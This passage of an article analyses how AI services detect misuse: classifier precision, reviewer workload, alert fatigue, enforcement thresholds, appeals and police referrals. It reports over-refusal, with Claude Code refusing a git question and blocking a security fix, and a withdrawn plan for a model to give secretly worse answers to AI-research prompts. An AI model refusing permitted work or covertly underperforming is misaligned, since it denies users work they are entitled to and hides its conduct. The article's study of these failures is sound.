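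According to 凤凰网, using the check as a real-time block lowered attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, because a blocked attacker learns immediately which wording to change. Anthropic instead uses it for later review, which doesn't give the attacker that signal.

Unlike a cascade, running self-assessment in parallel with a classifier catches more harmful conversations but raises more false flags. Suppose the classifier misses 10 percent of harmful conversations, self-assessment misses 22 percent, and their misses are independent. If either can raise a flag, only 2.2 percent of harmful conversations escape both, but the number of false flags is nearly the sum of what each would raise alone, about 199,000 a day. Parallel checks therefore suit the start of the process, where recall matters most, with sequential checks in the later stages.

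### How many reviewers it takes

Reviewing time depends on the number of flags, and the time spent per harmful conversation depends on precision:

minutes per harmful conversation found = minutes per review / precision

The table assumes that a review takes two minutes and that each reviewer reads for six hours a day. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation, which they don't.

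| Queue | Flags a day | Hours a day | Reviewers | Time per harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100,890 | 3,363 | 560 | 3.7 hours |
| Two stages, errors shared | 20,853 | 695 | 116 | 49 minutes |
| Two stages, errors independent | 1,855 | 62 | 10 | 4 minutes |

Two minutes is probably too short to review a long session in which a model has written code or used a computer. If each review took 20 minutes, even the last queue would need about 100 people.

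A team that can review slightly fewer flags than it receives will fall further behind each day. If 1,855 flags arrive each day and reviewers can read 1,800, the backlog grows by 55 a day and reaches about 20,000 in a year, so someone has to decide which flags to leave unread.

### Choosing what people read

The natural way to order a priority queue of flags is by expected harm, which is the corrected probability multiplied by the harm that would result from leaving the item alone. A conversation with a 60 percent chance of being a scam that would do 50 units of harm gets a priority of 30. One with a 0.1 percent chance of being a weapons attempt that would do 100,000 units of harm gets a priority of 100, so reviewers see it first.

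Reviewers may never reach the items at the bottom of such a queue. If they spend a small share of their time on a random sample of those items and of unflagged traffic, they can see whether the ranking still works. In Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, reviewers both audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

Grouping flags by account can greatly raise precision. Suppose the service's 10 million conversations come from 2 million accounts with five each, and 200 of these accounts produce all the harmful conversations. The classifier still flags 90 percent of harmful conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones, but the service reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a day. About 198 of the 200 harmful accounts meet that threshold. If false flags are independent, only about 20 harmless accounts do, so precision is 91 percent.

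But false flags cluster in certain accounts, because the same person keeps asking about the same subject. If 4,000 of the accounts belong to chemistry researchers whose false positive rate is 26 percent, about 460 of them would also reach three flags in a day. Precision would then fall to about 29 percent, and most of the accounts reaching three flags would belong to these researchers. Grouping flags by account also misses anyone who needs only one answer or spreads requests over many accounts.

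Anthropic groups its self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to staff, 凤凰网 reports. One customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations. Reviewing these individually at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, but staff can investigate them as a single case. Sumers and colleagues give reviewers summaries of many interactions, instead of separate flags, to catch misuse that is visible only as a pattern across interactions.

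Grouping requires someone to keep the data, but some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

Another approach sends people only the items a classifier is unsure about. *Safety-Flag* tested this with six general-purpose language models on seven benchmarks of about 200 items each. When people took over the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26 to 15 percent. Errors fell from 17 to 8 percent for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32 to 25 percent for OLMo-2-7B, because its confidence predicted its mistakes poorly.

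About half the benchmark items were harmful, so the result doesn't carry over directly to real traffic. Half of the example service's traffic is 5 million conversations a day. Prevalence also changes which items are uncertain. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the ones with an even chance of being harmful are those that score 0.9999 on a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A team that treated raw scores near 0.5 as uncertain would therefore fill its queue with harmless conversations.

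Unequal costs again move the range of probabilities worth reviewing. Suppose mistakenly blocking an item costs $20, missing a harmful one costs $20,000 and a review costs $2. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when the better automatic decision has an expected loss above $2. The expected loss from leaving an item alone exceeds $2 when its chance of harm is above 0.01 percent, and the expected loss from blocking it exceeds $2 when that chance is below 90 percent. Review is therefore worthwhile for probabilities between 0.01 and 90 percent, a range that is not centred on 50 percent.

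### People miss rare targets

People become worse at spotting a target when it is rare, so reviewers may be less reliable than the discussion so far assumes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when 1 in 10 did, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did.

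Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12 percent.

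Content review mostly involves text, for which there is less evidence. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 20, 5 or 1 percent of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent.

This gives the cascade a second advantage. About 1 percent of the first stage's flags are harmful, compared with nearly half of the second stage's. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to reviewers, a team reading the first stage's flags would find 630 of the 900 harmful conversations, while a team reading the second stage's flags would find about 795 of the 855. Reviewers would therefore find more harmful conversations even though the second stage discards 45 of them. These figures are only rough, since reading chats is quite different from searching suitcases.

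In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people take back their last answer, which largely stopped them from missing targets more often when targets were rare. They concluded that many misses were hasty key presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder, luggage-like images, people still often missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

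In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced people's errors with rare targets mainly to a shift in how much evidence they demand before reporting a target, not to a loss of ability to see it. Several attempts to reverse the shift failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback after each answer worked. The improvement lasted through later periods when targets were rare.

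Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener it was a test. This raises the apparent prevalence of weapons and lets airports measure each screener's miss rate. Real bombs are so rare that it is hard to establish whether the method helps screeners find them.

A review team could likewise add conversations known to be harmful to its queue. In a queue where 9 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, adding about 100 test conversations would raise the share to 10 percent and the workload by a tenth. By Wolfe's figures, that might cut the miss rate from about 30 to 16 percent. The tests would have to look like current misuse, or reviewers would only learn to recognise old cases. Reviewers would also have to read more disturbing material, which is a real drawback in areas such as child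 abuse.

Rarity can also push people's judgment the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had people decide whether research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject innocuous ones. Warning people about the effect or paying them to resist it did not prevent such shifts.

Feedback seems to determine which effect is stronger. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to report one if they got feedback after each answer, and more willing if they didn't. Content reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so they may gradually count more content as harmful as the worst users leave. Test conversations should therefore include harmless borderline cases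 with agreed labels, as well as harmful cases.

### Alert fatigue

People may also stop taking alarms seriously, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a tool from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

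The tool raised alerts for 18 percent of the hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12 percent, and its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Even 12 percent overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had often already noticed the sepsis. The tool identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. A safety team should likewise ask how many correct flags reveal misuse it would otherwise have missed.

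That study counted alerts but did not measure how staff reacted to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) did so in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. Merging duplicate flags is an easy first step for a review team.

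Staff seem to follow more alerts when the alerts are ranked by severity. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same software to warn about dangerous drug combinations. One displayed the warnings by severity and the other displayed them all alike. Staff followed 29 percent of moderately severe warnings at the first hospital and 10 percent at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100 and 34 percent, but the first hospital's system did not let doctors override those. The study compared only two hospitals, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

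More precise alerts may do more than better presentation to keep clinicians engaged. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed a different sepsis tool at five hospitals, where clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those. The study didn't compare the tool with a less precise version, so it doesn't prove that precision kept them engaged.

Security teams now face a similar surge in alerts from companies' own use of AI. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685 percent between February and June 2026 and that 94.1 percent were noise. A team that could just keep up in February could have read only about one in eight alerts by June.

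### When reviewed flags become training data

Reviewers' decisions provide labels for the next classifier with little extra work, but harmful conversations are heavily overrepresented among them. In the two-stage example, 46 percent of the reviewed conversations are harmful, compared with 0.01 percent of traffic, and both classifiers wrongly flagged every harmless conversation that reviewers see.

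Those mistakes are valuable training examples because they show the new model where the old one's boundary was wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. However, these mistakes distort corrected scores just as other borderline training examples do. If old first-stage false flags make up half of the harmless training examples but only 1 percent of harmless traffic, the prior correction makes the odds of harm 50 times too low for such conversations.

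The 145 harmful conversations that the system missed that day are a worse problem. Reviewers never see them, so they never enter the training data as harmful. If the developer draws harmless examples from unflagged traffic, some of the missed conversations will be labeled harmless. The next classifier then learns to miss the same kinds of misuse, and verification bias hides the problem.

Labels from a stronger model can similarly pass on that model's blind spots. Anthropic trained self-assessment on examples that Claude Mythos Preview had labelled, and 凤凰网 notes that the student model can't detect harms that its teacher can't identify. When the researchers left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples, detection of those harms hardly fell, so the method generalises beyond its examples. The test doesn't show whether the student can detect harms that the teacher mislabels.

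The developer can prevent much of this damage by recording the chance that each conversation had of being reviewed. It can then weight the examples as in the prevalence estimate to recover the mix in real traffic, provided that unflagged conversations also had some chance of review. Some weights can be so large that a few examples dominate training, so it is often better to train on the enriched data and then calibrate the classifier on the weighted sample.

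Reviewers who can see the classifier's score may also defer to it, which would make their labels less independent than they look. Having a second person label some of the same conversations without seeing the score would measure how often this happens. The developer should keep a random sample of traffic out of training and use it for testing, because a test set built from past flags would favour any classifier that resembles the old one.

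Review can change the traffic as well as the classifier. When Anthropic finds harmful outputs, it may adjust the model's training or standing instructions. Harmful replies then become rarer and the remaining ones look different, so the team has to re-estimate both their prevalence and the classifier's error rates.

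## Acting on flags: costs to users and limits on enforcement

The harm to a wrongly flagged user can range from getting an answer from a slightly weaker model to being questioned by the police. The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain a service has to be before it acts, so a service with several possible responses needs several thresholds.

### How much precision each response needs

The cost rule for choosing a threshold can also help choose a response. Let C be the harm a response does when the conversation is harmless, and B the harm it prevents when the conversation is harmful. The response is worthwhile when the chance that the conversation is harmful exceeds

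C / (C + B)

The table applies this to made-up costs for a moderately serious harm, such as a scam. The last column shows what evidence would be enough in the running example, where 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. There, 0.9 percent of the first classifier's flags are correct, compared with 46 percent of those that a second, independent classifier confirms. If reviewers then confirm 95 percent of the harmful conversations and 2 percent of the harmless ones, that leaves 812 harmful and 20 harmless conversations a day, a precision of about 98 percent.

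| Response | B divided by C | Chance of harm needed | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log for later analysis | 10,000 | 0.01% | None, so log everything |
| Warning | 1,000 | 0.1% | One classifier's flag |
| Weaker model's answer | 500 | 0.2% | One classifier's flag |
| Refusal | 50 | 2% | Two classifiers' flags |
| 24-hour suspension | 4 | 20% | Two classifiers' flags |
| Ban | 0.25 | 80% | A reviewer's confirmation |
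| Report to the police | 0.05 | 95% | A reviewer's confirmation |

No single threshold would work for all of these actions. If the service banned people on the first classifier's flag, it would make nearly 100,000 mistakes a day. Refusals can't wait for a reviewer, because the user would have the answer before the review was finished.

Even at 98 percent precision, reporting every confirmed conversation to the police would produce about 7,300 mistaken reports a year. Reviewers also confirm only that a user broke the rules, not that anyone is in danger. If 1 in 100 harmful conversations points to an imminent attack, only about 8 of the 832 confirmed ones do, so precision for imminent attacks is about 1 percent.

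But the required chance falls when more is at stake. If a timely report could save a life, B may be many times C, and the police might want to hear about a case with a 5 percent chance of being real.

### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged requests about biology and chemistry may go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Opus then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. Switching back may trigger another flag, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

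The same flag can cause more trouble for other users. Customers who reach the model through the API, the interface for other software, get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch between models in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had produced each answer.

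To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. The charges apply to biology, language-model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), but not to hacking. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges. Limiting charges to those categories makes sense, but Anthropic doesn't give the rates. At launch, it reported that less than 5 percent of sessions were flagged, but that figure includes correct flags as well as false positives.

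At launch, Anthropic planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling users, to one category of prompts: those that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that other critics feared it would undermine benchmarks and academic research. Anthropic gave way the next day and sent these requests openly to Opus 4.8. The critics were right to object, because users can't report mistaken flags that are hidden from them.

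### Access for verified professionals

Security professionals often need help with work that resembles an attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers them three levels of access.

| Access | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
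| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must show a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red-team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the highest level together. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities remain forbidden at every level.

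Verifying that a user is a professional lowers the prior probability that their request is misuse. If a request from an ordinary user has a 10 percent chance of being misuse, and misuse is a hundred times rarer among verified professionals, the same request from a verified professional has about a 0.1 percent chance. The chance may be even lower, because an alarming request is weaker evidence of misuse when it comes from a professional.

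Verification is also a screening test and makes both kinds of error. In an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and said that approved users might still be blocked from legitimate work (*Anthropic's Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*). The opposite error occurs when a criminal steals a verified account and gains its privileges. This risk is probably one reason Anthropic requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

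### Warnings, pauses and appeals

OpenAI typically warns ChatGPT users about problematic content or blocks the reply. It reserves bans for "egregious behavior", according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

In November 2026, OpenAI added an intermediate step to its child safety enforcement. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behaviour and pointing people towards help. A user who seeks material that sexualises children sees a warning, is directed to specialised support and loses access for 24 hours, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Repeat offenders risk a permanent ban. A 24-hour suspension is much less severe than a ban, but a false accusation this serious could still do real harm.

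*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. But false flags also tend to fall on the same users, since a crime novelist whose first chat triggers the classifier may well trigger it again with the next.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access, so a mistaken flag can affect more people. OpenAI says the systems are "still being calibrated" and may occasionally flag legitimate security work, but it expects them to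 affect only a small portion of traffic.

A good appeal process reduces the harm from wrongful suspensions and bans. OpenAI lets users appeal warnings, suspensions and closures through a link in the notification email. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 complained of a warning after ordinary web-page work and of an AI agent that "just said ‘No’". Outsiders can't verify this complaint, but if a model similar to the original classifier decides appeals, it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

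### Flags that go to the customer

Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 to catch misuse spread over many conversations, but many businesses in regulated industries found the retention difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that leaves the data in the customer's own cloud. Kovacs reports that this alternative entered public beta in November 2026.

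Customers can hold the encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer's reviewers, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

This arrangement works well against misuse by a rogue employee or a thief, since the employer wants to stop both and knows what its staff should be doing. It offers less protection if the misuse comes from the organisation itself. It also means customers hold the labels needed to calculate precision. Unless they share their verdicts, Anthropic can't tell how often these flags are right or use the mistakes to improve its classifiers.

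### Complaints from users

Some complaints are about questions that seem plainly harmless. The Understanding AI article reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after its launch, the weaker model answered instead. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude Code refused, on cybersecurity grounds, to answer a question about new configuration options in git, a tool that tracks changes to code.

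Other cases are less clear. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were working on. It found a simple flaw, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to having to show ID, wait for approval and give up any exemption from data retention. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, then confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

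Anthropic says people don't need verification to patch known problems. By that standard, blocking the repair was a mistake. But the engineer also wanted to test whether published attacks would work against the product, and Anthropic says validating exploits may require verification. The company lets organisations with an existing data-retention exemption keep that exemption for internal work. It also says it is trying to reduce false positives and that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards.

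### Reports to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company closed it after human review. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Police allege that the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

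O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not referred the attacker's account. It had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required. It had since relaxed those rules, so a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

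The classifier caught the first account, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed OpenAI's decision about whether to contact the police. That decision depended on how much evidence of danger OpenAI required. A separate system that looks for returning banned users missed the second account.

If a company loosens its rules for referring users to police, it will report more dangerous people but also more harmless ones. Suppose it closes 10,000 accounts for violent content, and 10 of the owners would go on to attack someone. Under strict rules it might refer 50 people, 4 of them dangerous, and under looser rules 500, 8 of them dangerous. Precision would fall from 8 to 1.6 percent, and the company would refer about 110 more harmless people for each additional dangerous one. Many people would accept that only if police began with a careful visit rather than an arrest.

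OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when the decision is difficult. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

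OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, but it did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate the referrals' precision.

One case that OpenAI cited to support its referrals involved a farmer whom Brazilian authorities held for 54 days over chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the man is guilty, but if he is innocent, an appeal to OpenAI cannot undo his detention. In either case, investigators should see the replies, because they can change what a message means.

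### How many child abuse reports prove relevant

Reports of child abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. This total does not equal the number of offenders because, as OpenAI explained in its report for the first half of 2025, several reports may concern the same user or content, and the total includes supplementary reports.

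Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from technology companies through NCMEC in 2024. It judged about 52 percent of them relevant under German criminal law and the remaining 99,000 or so not relevant.

Classifier errors account for only some irrelevant reports. Others come from users, or from software that matches files against known abuse images. An image may break a platform's rules or American law without being a crime in Germany, and police may be unable to tell whether the person shown is a child. American law allows fines for companies that knowingly fail to report apparent abuse material, which encourages them to report doubtful cases.

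The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained Irish police figures on 4,192 reports from 2020. Police confirmed about 20 percent as abuse material and classed about 11 percent as false positives. Most fell into neither group, so counting every unconfirmed report as a mistake would give an error rate of about 80 percent, about seven times the share that police classed as false positives.

These figures cover all kinds of detection on many platforms, so they can't establish the precision of any one classifier. But they show that irrelevant reports use up police time, whatever causes them.

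### False flags against missed harm

Critics of strict safeguards argue that false flags drive away legitimate users, discourage research and overload reviewers. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 is an example of a lost user, and the near-total refusals that Vals AI met in its biology and cybersecurity tests are an example of obstructed research. These cases show that the harm occurs, but not how often. The evidence on reviewers is stronger, since the German police alone handled 99,000 irrelevant reports in a year.

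Defenders reply that one miss can do more harm than many false flags. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. But we can't tell from attempts how much damage the safeguards prevented. The deaths in Tumbler Ridge show how much harm might follow a missed chance to intervene, though nobody knows whether a referral would have stopped the attack.

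The case for blocking requests is much stronger when only the newest models have the dangerous ability. If a freely available model can do the same work, a refusal does little to stop an attacker and may delay a defender who follows the rules. Anthropic says it designed its hacking safeguards to block abilities at the level of Mythos, its most capable line of models. That is the right target if the classifiers can distinguish requests that need those abilities from routine work.

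The argument for tolerating many false positives is strongest when the response to a flag is mild, such as refusing a request. A service can accept 50 mistaken refusals for every correct one without accepting the same ratio for reports to the police.

### What overseers need to see

An overseer needs the flag rate for each type of harm and each response to a flag, which shows how many people the system affects. Precision at every stage, measured on a random sample of that stage's flags, shows how often the service is right when it acts. Both figures should be available for groups likely to attract false flags, such as security professionals. Neither figure measures how much harmful content the system misses, so the overseer also needs an estimate of that amount, based partly on unflagged traffic, with its margin of error.

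Appeal outcomes are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the wrongly banned people appeal and 5 percent of the others do, there are 75 appeals, and a perfect review would reverse 30 bans. The company could report that it reversed 3 percent of its bans, and a critic could say that 40 percent of appeals succeeded, but the true error rate is 10 percent. To estimate that rate, the company would have to re-review a random sample of all its bans, including those that nobody appealed.

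The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, except small firms, to report at least once a year on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision, and they may not decide complaints by automated means alone. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which does not clearly cover private chats with a model. OpenAI lists reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025.

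The Act itself doesn't specify which error rate to publish. In the running example, the first classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, and 99 percent of its flags are wrong. A company could call either figure its error rate. A temporary 2021 EU regulation that allowed messaging services to scan for child abuse was more specific, requiring providers that relied on it to publish the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material to NCMEC, but not to publish how often those reports are wrong.

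OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of account bans or automatically ended chats. The referral figures would be meaningful only if OpenAI also published how many cases reviewers considered and what the police concluded about those they received.
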